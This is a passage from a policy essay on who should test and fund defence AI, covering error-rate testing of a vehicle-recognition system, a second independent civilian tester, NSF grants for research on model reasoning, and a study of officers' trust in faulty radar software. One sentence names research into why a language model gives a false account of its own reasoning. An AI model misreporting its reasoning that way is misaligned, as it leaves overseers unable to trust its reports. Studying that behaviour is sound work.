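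If testers show the system 300 civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 1 per cent. The rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake. The vehicles also have to look like those the system will encounter in use, filmed by the same sensors in similar places. The military has that footage, and much of it is secret. The testing should therefore stay in the defence ministry, which can also stop the system from entering service.

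But the officials who want to buy the system should not be the only people who test it. The Pentagon has an office for operational testing that is separate from the buyers, but it still answers to the Secretary of Defense. Congress should also pay a small team of civilians with clearances, perhaps at CAISI, to repeat some of the tests and report to Congress, in secret where necessary.

Suppose the military and civilian testers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both teams miss it is 4 per cent. That chance will be higher if they use the same footage and methods, so the civilians should choose some of their own. Moving the whole job to CAISI would again leave only one team, and the chance of a miss would be 20 per cent or worse, since the civilians would know less about the system. Here, funding a second tester separately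 is clearly better than transferring the work.

### Studying how models reason

The case for a civilian sponsor is much stronger for basic research on how models reason. A team studying why a language model gives a false account of its own reasoning doesn't need soldiers or secret data, and hospitals, banks and the army could all use the answer.

Even so, DARPA should not cancel its projects and tell the researchers to apply to NSF. The researchers would face the low success rates and small awards that made this so damaging for social scientists. Congress should instead give NSF a separate budget line for grants as large as those in AI Forge. With $20 million, the sum that NSF and two philanthropies put into Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF could fund 13 projects at $1.5 million each. It would choose the projects through its own peer review, and CAISI, which already works with the companies,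 could negotiate access to their models.

AI Forge could continue alongside this programme, and researchers in the two would probably study different questions. For example, NSF could fund someone to test DARPA's view that military systems should keep learning in the field.

If Congress will not provide new money, a joint programme would be the next best choice. NSF could select half of the AI Forge projects while the Pentagon pays for all of them. That would bring in independent reviewers quickly, but the Pentagon could end it after one round, as happened in 2009. A full transfer makes sense only if it includes the access to models and the money comes in its own budget line, as it did for the materials laboratories.

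### Studying officers' trust in AI advice

The experiment with officers and faulty radar software needs a defence body, which has the officers and the simulators. But the Pentagon wants its officers to use AI and ended its social science programme in 2025, so it should not control the study alone.

Suppose each officer sees 50 recommendations from the software, of which 10 are wrong. On average, officers follow six of the 10 wrong ones (60 per cent) and reject four of the 40 right ones (10 per cent). An official who wants to bring in the software quickly might mention only the 10 per cent and ask for training to make officers less sceptical, while a critic might mention only the 60 per cent. Before they start, the researchers should commit to publishing both figures.

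A joint programme suits this study best, but, unlike in 2008, the civilian agency should fund the project as well as choose it. It should also hold the data, while the Navy provides the officers and the simulator. Commanders should not see individual results, or officers may give the answers they think their superiors want. The Navy could have 30 days before publication to remove details of real radar systems, but it should have no power to block the findings.

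The hard part is finding a civilian agency to fund the study. NSF's social science directorate would have been the natural choice, but NSF is closing it. NIST may now be a better choice because it already runs CAISI and works with DARPA on AIQ. Civilian funding could also allow the study to continue if the Pentagon changed its mind. If the Navy withdrew its officers, the researchers could study doctors using diagnostic software instead, though they would learn less about decisions to fire weapons.
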